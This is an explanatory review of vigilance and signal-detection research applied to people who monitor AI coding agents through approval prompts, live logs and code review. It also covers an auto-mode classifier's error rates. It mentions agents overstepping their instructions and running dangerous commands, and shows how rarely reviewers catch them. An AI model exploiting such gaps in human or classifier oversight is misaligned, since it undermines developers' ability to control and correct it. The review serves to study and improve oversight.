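# Human monitoring of AI agent actions and sustained attention under multitask load

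## Terms and measures for monitoring an automated system

Human monitoring of automation means supervising a machine that acts largely on its own and stepping in when it goes wrong. Psychologists took up the subject during the Second World War. In 1943, Norman Mackworth began to study why British radar operators were missing German submarines (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). Today the machine is often an AI agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or using a browser. Software developers have adopted agents quickly. In a 2025 industry survey, 31% of developers used them, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 put the share at 59% (cited in Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*).

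In an ordinary hour of this work, a developer might be writing a report in one window while a coding agent updates a payment program in another. Lines scroll past in the second window as the agent opens files, edits them and runs tests. Every few minutes it stops and asks for permission to run a command. The developer glances across, reads a line or two, clicks "allow" and goes back to the report. When the agent finishes, the developer reads through the changes and accepts them.

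### Watching, approving and checking

That hour contains three jobs: watching a live stream of actions, answering approval prompts, and checking finished work. Studies of developers make similar distinctions. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. They found that monitoring the agent in real time and reviewing its finished work were separate kinds of work, as were configuring the agent in advance and planning the task with it. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) also treats monitoring and review as separate stages and traces how people move between them. A developer who finds an error in review may instruct the agent again, which leads back to monitoring, or may fix the code by hand, which leads back to review.

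Watching a live stream requires attention with no natural stopping point. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* (Chan and Chan, 2022) compares it with lifeguarding, because the watcher faces an unknown number of critical events among long stretches of harmless ones and responds only when one appears. The events may also be brief. In the paper's first experiment, one of 35 coloured discs turned green for two seconds and then changed again, and anyone looking elsewhere missed it for good. The text of an agent's log usually stays available to a reader who scrolls back, but the agent sets the pace, and by then the action has already happened. A watcher who doesn't respond also leaves no record of whether they were watching.

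An approval prompt is a pause in which an agent asks a person to allow or refuse one proposed action. In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks before running commands or modifying files. The prompt alerts the developer, who does not need to watch for it but must switch from other work to a half-remembered task, which is difficult. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that a proper decision requires the approver to know the subject, foresee unintended outcomes, and keep in mind the agent's plan, current state and past actions. That is a lot to keep in mind for each prompt when there are dozens a day. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many such prompts.

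A developer reviewing finished work chooses when to start, how fast to read and when to stop, so the load falls on comprehension and on remembering what the work was for. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they reviewed long records of an agent's steps, while summaries shortened the reading but could hide the errors. A silent defect is an error that the available checks do not reveal. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a controlled study with 36 participants, used agent outputs that were correct, had a defect exposed by a visible failure, or had a plausible defect that nothing exposed. Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated passing tests as proof of correctness, which lets silent defects through.

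Carefully reviewing an agent's code does not guarantee carefully reviewing its actions. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Code review cannot make up for this, because a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, without leaving any mark in the code. The figure relies on self-reports from a sample that the researchers did not design to be representative, and it does not measure how many dangerous actions go unnoticed.

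### Attention, signals and rates

Alertness is a general readiness to respond. Sustained attention, or vigilance, means staying ready over a long period to detect infrequent and unpredictable signals. Divided attention means sharing attention between two or more tasks at once. The developer in the scene may be wide awake and sustaining attention, but on the report. Hemmerich and colleagues would reserve "vigilance" for monitoring where little happens, such as driving on an empty highway, and "sustained attention" for busier work, such as driving in rush-hour traffic. They note that researchers often use the two terms interchangeably.

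A signal is an event the monitor must detect, such as a failure or a dangerous command. Prevalence is the share of inspected items that are signals, and event rate is the number of items, signals or not, that a person has to inspect per minute. Suppose an agent takes 12 actions a minute for two hours and three of them are dangerous. Someone watching every action faces an event rate of 12 and a prevalence of 3 in 1,440, or about 0.2%. If the agent asks permission for only 40 of those actions, including the three dangerous ones, someone who only answers the prompts sees an average of one item every three minutes and a prevalence of 7.5%. Because prevalence depends on which items the person inspects, anyone reporting it has to say what those items were.

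Signals also differ in salience, the degree to which they stand out. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* describes an experiment by Sawyer and colleagues on event rate and salience that used a display similar to an agent log. Participants watched a colourless list of network connections, to which two new entries were added at intervals, and had to notice when the address and port number of a new entry matched one already on the display. A matching entry would not look wrong by itself. Dangerous agent actions can also look normal out of context. For example, a deletion command that is routine in a scratch folder would be ruinous in a live database.

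Every judgement about an item has one of four outcomes. For an approval prompt, refusing a dangerous action is a hit and allowing it is a miss. Refusing a harmless action is a false alarm. Allowing it is called a correct rejection because the person has rejected the idea that a signal is present, even though they clicked "allow". The hit rate, or detection rate, is hits divided by all signals. The false-alarm rate is false alarms divided by all non-signals.

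A live stream is not divided into countable events the way prompts are, so a watcher who stays silent for an hour has made an unknown number of correct rejections. Cummins, Lindstead and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Discrimination of Auditory Alerts in Single- and Dual-Task Conditions*, solved this problem by dividing a recording of truck noise into intervals of 5 to 10 seconds, half of which began with an alert. The 20 listeners did not know where the intervals began. A response in the first 2.35 seconds counted as a hit if the interval contained an alert and as a false alarm if it did not. Any false-alarm rate for live monitoring depends on the response window chosen.

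### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty. It is mainly used to measure separately how well an observer can tell signals from non-signals and how readily the observer says "yes".

The theory assumes that each item gives the observer some amount of evidence, such as how suspicious the command in an approval prompt looks. Most harmless commands look innocent, but a few look alarming. Dangerous commands look more suspicious on average, but some look ordinary. Plotted by how suspicious they look, the two groups form overlapping bell curves. The observer picks a cut-off, called the criterion, and reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds it. The hit rate is the share of dangerous commands above the criterion, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless commands above it.

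Lowering the cut-off raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and raising it lowers both. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains that hits can rise while false alarms fall only if the signal and noise distributions overlap less. McMaster University's *Signal Detection Theory Handout* gives the example of two equally trained doctors looking for a tumour in the same scan. The doctor who fears missing an early cancer says "yes" more readily than the one who fears needless surgery, because they apply different criteria to the same information.

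Two formulas turn the observed rates into measures:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′ (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in those units, and a d′ of 0 means the observer cannot tell signals from non-signals. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the point where the curves cross. It is positive when the observer is reluctant to report a signal and negative when the observer reports one readily.

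A reviewer who refuses 84% of dangerous commands and 16% of harmless ones has d′ = 1 − (−1) = 2 and c = −½(1 − 1) = 0. A second reviewer with the same d′ but a c of 1 refuses only 2.3% of harmless commands and 50% of dangerous ones. This reviewer is just as good at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones, but lets through half of the dangerous commands, compared with 16% for the first reviewer. The table also includes Stanislaw and Todorov's worked case, in which the observer leans towards "yes", and a reviewer who tosses a coin.

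| Reviewer | Dangerous commands refused | Harmless commands refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Reluctant to refuse | 50% | 2.3% | 2 | 1 |
| Quick to refuse | 93.3% | 30.9% | 2 | −0.5 |
| Coin-tosser | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

d′ is free of the observer's bias only if both curves are normal and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov point out that yes-or-no answers alone are not enough to test this. d′ also can't be calculated from rates of 0% or 100%, because their z values are infinite. A common fix is to replace a rate of zero with 0.5 divided by the number of items. This gives a z of −1.96 for a reviewer who refused none of 20 harmless prompts and −2.81 for one who refused none of 200. The second reviewer then appears more sensitive by 0.85 only because they answered more prompts. Monitoring studies often have this problem, since signals are few and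 many people hardly ever raise a false alarm.

### What detection rates and approval rates leave out

The table shows why a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. A discerning reviewer who is reluctant to stop actions and a reviewer who decides by coin flip can both score 50%, while a reviewer who refuses everything scores 100%. Over the two-hour stream of 1,440 actions, the neutral reviewer would stop about 230 harmless actions to catch two or three dangerous ones, which is one reason the best criterion depends on how rare signals are.

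The same ambiguity affects any change in detection, including the decline that often comes with time on watch. Suppose the neutral reviewer's hit rate drops from 84% to 50% during a long session. If the false-alarm rate has also dropped, to 2.3%, the reviewer discriminates as well as before but has become more reluctant to refuse. If it has risen to 50%, the reviewer can no longer tell which actions to refuse. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) warn that classic vigilance experiments often cannot separate these explanations, because participants raise so few false alarms at the start that the rate has no room to fall. The right remedy depends on the explanation, since changing instructions or incentives might shift a reviewer's criterion but would do little for a reviewer who cannot see the problem.

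Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both error rates for a classifier, a model that judges the agent's actions in place of a person. A fast first pass wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Adding a slower second pass over the flagged actions cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. By the formulas above, c rose from about −0.1 to 0.8 and d′ from about 2.9 to 3.6, though these values are rough because there were only 52 dangerous cases. The detection rate alone, which fell from 93% to 83%, would have made the second pass look like a plain loss.

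An approval rate, the share of prompts that people allow, says even less about whether review works. It mixes hits and false alarms in proportions that prevalence sets:

approval rate = 1 − [prevalence × hit rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate]

If 10 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous, a reviewer who refuses all 10 and 20 harmless ones has an approval rate of 97%. So does a reviewer who refuses 30 harmless prompts and approves every dangerous one. At this prevalence, a 97% approval rate means the false-alarm rate is between about 2% and 3%, but the hit rate could be anything from zero to 100%. Mitchell and colleagues also see a danger in developers treating approvals as evidence of success when they train or evaluate agents, because a tired reviewer's approval counts the same as a careful reviewer's.

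Measuring detection requires knowing which items were dangerous, either by re-examining past decisions or by inserting known problems, called planted tests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts and that, in a separate experiment, paid testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. It does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they did so 3% of the time, matching the refusal rate of ordinary users, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their c about 1.5, meaning that they could distinguish dangerous commands from harmless ones to some extent but approved almost everything. If they also refused 13.6% of harmless commands, their d′ would be zero.

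## How detection declines with time on watch

The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection, or the slowing of responses, over the course of a watch. The Royal Air Force had asked Norman Mackworth about submarines it was failing to detect, and in 1948 he demonstrated the decrement in the laboratory with a task that looked very easy.

### Mackworth's clock

Each participant watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface, like a clock hand on a face without numbers. The pointer moved one step a second. Occasionally it jumped two steps at once, and the participant had to report the jump. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, says there were 12 jumps in 20 minutes. This agrees with the computerised version that Ouyang (2011) documents in *Macworth Clock Vigilance Test*, which has 12 jumps in each half hour, all within the first 20 minutes. At one move a second, the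 pointer makes 1,800 moves in half an hour, so the event rate was 60 a minute and the prevalence of jumps was about 0.7%.

Some participants watched for two hours without a break. Their detection accuracy dropped by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more gradually. Others rested for half an hour between two half-hour watches, and their accuracy recovered fully.

In two further conditions, Mackworth gave people something else to attend to during the two hours. One group also waited for a telephone call, which lowered their detection overall. When the call came after an hour and urged them to try harder, their detection rose sharply. Another group had a second display showing an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour, when they should expect more signals, but this warning made no difference. The improvement after the telephone call matters for any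 explanation of the decrement because it shows that people who had been missing jumps could still see them.

### What "about 30 minutes" means

In the experiments, most of the average decline in detection happens within about the first half hour. People often assume instead that a person can watch for half an hour before attention starts to fail.

Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies in which people watched for a simple visual signal. Plotted together, the detection rates showed no clear pattern, so time on watch alone predicted almost nothing. A common curve appeared only when Teichner grouped the studies by participants' initial detection rates. Detection fell by about 10 percentage points on average, with half of the loss in the first 15 minutes and nearly all of it by 35 minutes. Many studies found much larger losses, and about as many found smaller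 ones.

The curve is often repeated, but it is rough. Few studies had properly measured detection before the watch began, so Teichner used the best score from the first 30 minutes as the starting level. This makes some decline likely even if detection ability doesn't change, because a score that is high by luck tends to be followed by a lower one. Many studies also reported a single detection rate for each 10, 20 or 30 minutes, which hides the steepest part of the decline.

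Other reviews put the start of the decline well before the half-hour mark. Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023), in *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, say it typically begins within 15 minutes, and in as little as eight in demanding conditions. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter, describes declines within the first few minutes. These are all group averages, and Hemmerich and colleagues point out that the smooth curve that fits a group seldom fits the individuals in it.

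Relieving watchers every 30 minutes would replace them after the steepest part of the average decline in detection. The curve has nearly levelled off by then, so it gives no reason to expect a sudden drop just after 30 minutes.

### What makes the decline steeper

The chapter identifies event rate as probably the most powerful feature of the display. People detect fewer signals, and detect them more slowly, when harmless events come at 30 a minute than when they come at five, and detection usually declines more steeply over time. The effect remains when experimenters add signals to keep the prevalence constant, so it is not just a result of signals becoming a smaller share of events. Irregular timing also makes detection worse, since people can't rest between events if they don't know when the next one is due. An AI agent's actions arrive irregularly, in bursts and pauses.

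Detection also declines more steeply when signals are faint or brief. In one version of the clock, the pointer swept continuously and the signal was a short pause. Teichner's plots of these data show large losses for the shortest pauses and much smaller ones for pauses of 0.6 or 0.8 seconds. Strengthening the stimuli can reverse a decline that has already begun. When experimenters abruptly made a series of sounds louder halfway through a watch, detection improved for the rest of the session.

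The role of memory is more disputed. In the late 1970s, Raja Parasuraman and Roy Davies divided vigilance tasks into simultaneous and successive ones. In a simultaneous task, everything needed for the judgement is in view, such as when the watcher looks for a pair of lines of unequal length. In a successive task, the watcher has to compare what is in view with a remembered standard, such as when looking for occasional pairs in which both lines are longer than usual. Parasuraman concluded that sensitivity declined only in successive tasks with a high event rate, roughly 24 or more events a minute.

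*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes Parasuraman's test of this. Participants listened for 45 minutes to sounds that came 15 or 30 times a minute. In the simultaneous version, each sound was a burst of noise, and the signal was a tone inside it. In the successive version, each sound was a tone, and the signal was a slightly louder one. Hits and false alarms both fell in all four combinations of version and rate, which indicates a rising criterion. Sensitivity fell only in the successive version at 30 sounds a minute.

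In 1995, See and colleagues tested the idea against a much larger body of evidence, 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. For each condition they took the drop in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch and divided it by a measure of the random scatter in the scores. The average was 0.71, and sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions. They also separated sensory stimuli, such as lights and tones, from cognitive ones, such as letters and digits. Klein and Feltmate reproduce the average loss of sensitivity for each kind of task, shown here with the number of conditions in brackets:

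| Kind of task | Loss with slow events | Loss with fast events |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, with sensory stimuli | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) |
| Simultaneous, with cognitive stimuli | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) |
| Successive, with sensory stimuli | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
| Successive, with cognitive stimuli | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) |

The largest loss was for slow simultaneous tasks with sensory stimuli, contrary to Parasuraman's rule, under which only successive tasks with fast events would show a substantial loss. Faster events went with larger losses in only two of the four combinations of task type and stimulus type. From the slowest rates to the fastest, the predicted loss rose from near zero to about 1.0 in successive tasks with sensory stimuli, and from near zero to about 0.5 in simultaneous tasks with cognitive stimuli. In the other two combinations, faster events went with slightly smaller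 losses.

Reading an agent's log is a successive task with cognitive stimuli, because the reader compares text with an instruction given earlier. Only eight of the conditions used such a task, and only three of those had a low event rate. Twelve actions a minute is a low event rate, so monitoring an agent that works at that pace falls in one of the least studied groups in the table.

Later experiments suggest that having to remember a standard may slow people down more than it makes them err. Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, had people watch pairs of coloured letters for 40 minutes, with 40 signals among 1,200 pairs. One group looked for a mismatch between the letters (a simultaneous task), and the other for a combination they had to remember (a successive task). The researchers had adjusted the display time to each person's ability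 beforehand. Performance declined more steeply in the successive task only when the analysis counted slow responses as misses. Curley, Rhodes and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination*, had 30 adults do both kinds of task with pairs of lines. Accuracy fell from 91% to 89% after the first quarter, with no difference between the tasks. False alarms were more common in the simultaneous task, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. If relying on memory mainly slows people down, it should impair someone watching a live stream more than someone answering a prompt that waits.

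Adding complexity can steepen the decline or remove it. When Harry Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once, detection began to fall from the first signal. Jack Adams and colleagues used six to 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although their participants missed signals throughout. The absence of a decline can therefore mean that performance was mediocre from the start. Practice may explain part of the disagreement between studies. Fisk and Schneider found no decline in people who had practised for several hundred trials, until detection became automatic. Such practice is easier to arrange for a double jump, which always looks the same, than for an AI agent's mistakes.

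### Rival explanations

People keeping watch report high mental workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire. Grier (2003) cited these scores against researchers' long-held assumption that watching is tedious but undemanding, and that people miss signals because they are under-aroused. Other measures also suggest that watching is demanding. In one study described in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, reported fatigue rose by 120% over a 40-minute watch, and in another a three-hour watch raised stress hormones.

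These findings support the resource-depletion theory, which holds that watching uses up a limited supply of attention faster than it can recover. If the theory is right, harder tasks should produce steeper declines, and mind-wandering should become rarer as the watch goes on because it would draw on the same shrinking supply.

Underload theories attribute the decline to monotony, because people with so little to do begin to respond automatically or their minds wander. If so, a more engaging task should reduce the decline, and stray thoughts should become more common over time.

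The evidence does not settle whether depletion or mind-wandering better explains the decline. Watching is effortful, as the depletion theory requires, and stray thoughts increase, as the mind-wandering theory requires. Hemmerich and colleagues cite some studies in which harder tasks made the decline worse and others in which easier tasks did. One experiment found a marked decline at both low and high mental load but none at an intermediate load, though attempts to replicate that result have not always succeeded.

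Thomson and colleagues proposed resource-control theory as a compromise in 2015. They hold that the total supply of attention stays constant and that mind wandering is the mind's default state. Keeping attention on a task requires executive control, the ability to keep to a goal and suppress what competes with it. As this control weakens, more attention goes to mind wandering. Detection suffers once the task gets less attention than it needs, so people could let their minds wander a good deal during an easy task before their detection declined. The theory also implies that people whose control stays steady should keep detecting signals as well as before.

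Luna, Tortajada and colleagues (2022), in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, tested that implication on 617 people and analysed data from 589. The task ran for about 33 minutes without a pause. In most trials, participants saw five arrows and reported which way the middle one pointed. In half of these trials, the surrounding arrows pointed the other way, and the extra time and errors this caused measured executive control. The signal, which appeared in one trial in five, was a middle arrow placed slightly too high or too low, and participants had to press a different key when they saw it. In another fifth of trials, they stopped a countdown as fast as possible, which measured alertness.

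Executive control and detection both declined over the six blocks. Detection fell more steeply in the third of participants whose control weakened most than in the third whose control did not weaken, and a second dataset gave the same result. But detection still declined in the latter group, which the theory cannot explain if loss of control is the main cause. The correlation between the two declines had a magnitude of only 0.14, which would account for about 2% of the differences between people. It may have been weak partly because individual changes in control were hard to estimate reliably. The results for the countdown were inconsistent between the two datasets. The study also did not measure mind wandering, and because it was correlational, it could not show that a loss of control causes missed signals.

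The opportunity-cost theory attributes the decline to motivation. People weigh, mostly without noticing, the benefit of staying on a task against the value of doing something else. Attention drifts when something else seems more worthwhile, and it should return when watching becomes more valuable. Luna and colleagues cite two experiments that fit this theory. In one, an unexpected monetary reward after an hour partly reversed the decline, and in the other, the prospect of losing a large amount of money for an error reduced it. The telephone call in Mackworth's experiment also fits. A developer who has an unfinished report open in the next window can always turn to it instead of watching the agent.

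Quick recovery without rest is hard for the depletion theory to explain, but it does not refute the theory. Some researchers suggest that brain cells draw on a reserve of energy, glycogen, when the reward justifies it. If so, a tired watcher could improve briefly and then decline again, and in at least one experiment rewards did help only briefly. Hemmerich and colleagues note that no one has yet shown that these reserves play a causal role. Klein and Feltmate think the decline has several causes that operate at once, in proportions that vary with the situation.

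### Sensitivity, criterion or lapses

Besides proposing theories of why people miss more signals, researchers have disputed for more than 60 years what changes in people's judgements when they do. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that the watchers' criterion rose, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor concluded that their sensitivity fell. The psychologist John Swets reviewed the field in the late 1970s and found that the criterion rose consistently, while sensitivity usually held. Where sensitivity fell significantly, it fell by about 20%. A later meta-analysis by See and colleagues found losses of sensitivity nearly everywhere.

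Some of those losses may be artefacts of the problem that Skinner and Giesbrecht warn about, false-alarm rates too low to fall any further. Suppose a watcher's hit rate drops from 84% to 50% between the first and last parts of the watch, with no false alarms on 50 harmless events in either part. The usual correction for zero sets the false-alarm rate at 1% both times, so d′ appears to fall from 3.3 to 2.3. But if the true rate began at 1%, a rise in the criterion alone could have produced the same drop in hits while reducing the false-alarm rate to about one in 2,300, a change that 50 events are too few to detect.

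Thomson and colleagues showed the problem in an experiment in which people watched a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. For one group, the stream also included occasional lures, the names of animals without four legs. Lures drew more false alarms than the names of ordinary objects did. Sensitivity seemed to decline when the researchers counted responses to every word, but when they compared only targets with lures, it held steady and only the criterion changed. Klein and Feltmate accept that low false-alarm rates can create a spurious loss of sensitivity, but they don't think this justifies dismissing all such losses.

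A third possibility is that the watcher stops watching for a while. If the neutral reviewer from the earlier example, who stops 84% of dangerous actions and 16% of harmless ones, looks away 40% of the time, the overall hit rate falls to 50% and the false-alarm rate to 9.6%. By the standard formulas, d′ drops from 2 to 1.3 and c rises from 0 to 0.65, although the reviewer's judgement while looking has not changed.

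Researchers can separate lapses from the other two changes by varying signal strength, because a person who isn't attending will miss even the most obvious signals. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment of this kind that found all three changes, with lower sensitivity, a higher criterion and more lapses. When other researchers applied the same method to a large dataset from the arrow task, they found evidence of lapses in place of the apparent loss of sensitivity.

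The newest results still disagree. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) found that the decrement reflected a change in criterion rather than a loss of sensitivity. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 people watched a stream of images for the few that stayed on screen slightly longer, and their sensitivity fell while their criterion rose. A rising criterion is the most consistent finding across the decades. Whether sensitivity also falls seems to depend on the task, and lapses may explain some apparent declines. For someone supervising an agent, lapses are the first cause to suspect, because making a dangerous command easier to recognise does little for a person who is reading something else.

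### Why no single safe duration follows

Peter Hancock has argued that the vigilance decrement is iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment. In his view, experimenters create the decline by making people watch something that means nothing to them, such as a clock hand whose double jumps they can miss without consequence. Some evidence is consistent with this view. People do better when they control the pace of the task, and Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study of mammogram reading, where a miss can be fatal, in which sensitivity did not fall over time.

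Several cases count against the idea that the decrement exists only in the laboratory. The wartime radar operators showed it despite being trained and motivated, and submarines mattered to them. Hemmerich and colleagues also cite declines in automated driving and military surveillance. In a three-hour sentry exercise described in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, soldiers became slower to detect pop-up silhouettes of enemy troops. These cases do not refute Hancock's point about imposition, because the radar operators and sentries were also watching under orders. A person who chooses to follow an agent's work closely may stay attentive longer than one whose employer requires it, though a sense of purpose does not guarantee detection.

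The researchers who ran the sentry exercise recommended limiting such duty to an hour or less. That may be sensible for sentries, but a limit like this doesn't transfer to other work, because the decline varies with the event rate, the strength of the signals, the reward for catching them and the state of the watcher. On a simulated radar task, for example, detection fell from 100% to 70% as time without sleep rose from 6 hours to 66.

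A time limit also doesn't help with signals that people miss while they are still fresh. Suppose an agent takes three dangerous actions during a watch and the watcher has a 90% chance of catching each one. The chance of missing at least one is 27%. If detection drops by 10 points, the average loss in Teichner's studies, that chance rises to 49%. Relieving the watcher in time might prevent the increase, but the chance of missing at least one would still be 27%.

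## Why rare problems are missed

People miss some signals even before they get tired, partly because the signals are rare. When signals become rare, people miss a larger share of them, which is called the low-prevalence effect. For example, a person is more likely to miss a problem that appears in one item out of a hundred than the same problem when it appears in every second item.

### Missing what stays on the screen

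In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) gave volunteers a task a little like screening luggage. Volunteers looked at pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects on a noisy background and decided whether any of the objects was a tool. Each picture stayed up until they answered, and they were then told whether they were right. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

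This differs from the vigilance decrement because the rarity of the signals changed, not the time on watch. The tool also stayed in view for as long as the volunteer wanted to look, unlike a double jump of Mackworth's clock hand.

Fatigue does not explain the result either. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff ran a similar experiment with 20 people. Half of them started with the pictures in which tools were rare, and the order made no systematic difference.

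Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many of the misses were slips of the hand. Someone who has pressed the "no tool" key fifty times in a row may press it again just as they notice a tool. To test this, the researchers let half of the participants reverse their previous answer by pressing another key. As prevalence fell from 50% to 10% to 2%, participants without that option missed 10%, 19% and 31% of the tools, while those with it missed 4%, 10% and 10%. People can easily make the same slip with approval prompts, but noticing it a second later may not help if the command has already run.

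Slips do not explain every missed rare target. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported in 2009 that people still frequently missed some kinds of rare target even when they could correct themselves. Slips are also unlikely to explain misses in radiology, where readers typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Fleck and Mitroff took this as a reason to doubt that rarity caused radiologists' misses at all.

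### Radiologists and airport screeners

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect in a working clinic. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an added case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

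The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, which would have made the difference in results smaller. But a false alarm in the laboratory did not send a healthy woman for further tests, so readers there had less reason to avoid one, and this may explain some of the difference.

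Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained screeners miss rare targets too. The frequency of targets in real airports is hard to determine. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, point out that screeners also look for prohibited items other than weapons, and that some airports add fictitious threats to the X-ray images as tests. Screeners therefore find something more often than the rarity of real weapons would suggest.

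People can miss rare kinds of target even when targets overall are common. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for illegal items in bags. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%. Players had also had less practice with the rarest items, which may have added to the effect of rarity. Similarly, a developer who often catches an AI agent's small mistakes could miss a leaked password if they have never seen the agent leak one.

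### The best criterion for an ideal observer

An observer who wants to make as few errors as possible should miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare, and signal detection theory gives the size of the increase.

An item's likelihood ratio is the height of the signal curve at the item's level of suspicion divided by the height of the non-signal curve at the same level. A ratio of 5 means that a signal is five times as likely as a non-signal to look this suspicious. The observer multiplies the ratio by the odds before looking to get the odds that the item is a signal. At 1% prevalence, the odds before looking are 1 to 99, so a somewhat suspicious item with a ratio of 5 is a signal only about one time in 21.

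The observer also has to consider what each answer is worth. If the item is a signal, saying "yes" gains the value of a hit and avoids the cost of a miss. If it is not, saying "yes" incurs the cost of a false alarm and gives up the value of a correct rejection. The best criterion lies where the expected gain and the expected loss are equal. The likelihood ratio at that point is β (beta):

ln β = ln[P(no signal) / P(signal)] + ln[(cost of false alarm + value of correct rejection) / (cost of miss + value of hit)]

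c = ln β / d′

ln is the natural logarithm and P is a probability. The first term depends only on prevalence and the second only on what is at stake. The second formula assumes two normal curves of equal width. The log likelihood ratio is then zero where the curves cross and rises by d′ with each unit of evidence, so dividing ln β by d′ gives the position of the cut-off relative to the crossing point.

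For an observer with a d′ of 2 who counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and gives hits and correct rejections equal value, the best criteria are as follows:

| Prevalence | Best c | Signals missed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 1.10 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 2.30 | 90% | 0.05% |

When signals are rare, a screener can make the fewest total errors while missing 90% of them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 bags contain a weapon. A screener who keeps c at 0 misses 16 weapons and stops about 1,570 harmless bags. With c at 2.30, the screener misses 90 weapons and stops about five harmless bags, for a total of about 95 errors, compared with 100 if every bag were let through.

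Few people would run an airport that way, because a missed weapon is much worse than a needless search. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, and correct answers have no separate value, the second term becomes −ln 99 and cancels the first, so the best c is 0 again, even at 1% prevalence. If one needless search counts as one unit of harm, the screener with c at 0 causes about 3,140 units, and the one with c at 2.30 causes about 8,940.

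Better sensitivity reduces the trade-off between misses and false alarms. With a d′ of 4, equal costs and 1% prevalence, the best criterion misses about 20% of signals instead of 90%.

### Which part is sensible and which is error

Raising the criterion for rare signals is sensible when misses and false alarms are about equally harmful. It becomes a mistake when misses are much more harmful and the observer doesn't account for this. Slips, in which the observer presses the wrong key, are mistakes regardless of how harmful each type of error is, because they don't prevent any false alarms.

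Fleck and Mitroff's averages allow a rough comparison between people and an ideal observer. Among participants who could not correct their answers, d′ was about 3.7 both when half of the pictures contained a tool and when 2% did, while c rose from about 0.6 to 1.4. If misses and false alarms were equally bad, the best c would have risen from 0 to about 1.0. People were more reluctant to report a tool than the ideal observer at both rates, but their reluctance increased slightly less than it should have when tools were rare.

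But the researchers had told people to treat tools as dangerous items that it was imperative not to miss, rather than to make as few errors as possible. At that prevalence, a criterion (c) of 1.4 suits someone who thinks a false alarm is about three times as bad as a miss. Slips account for part of that figure, but the instruction clearly did not lower the criterion enough.

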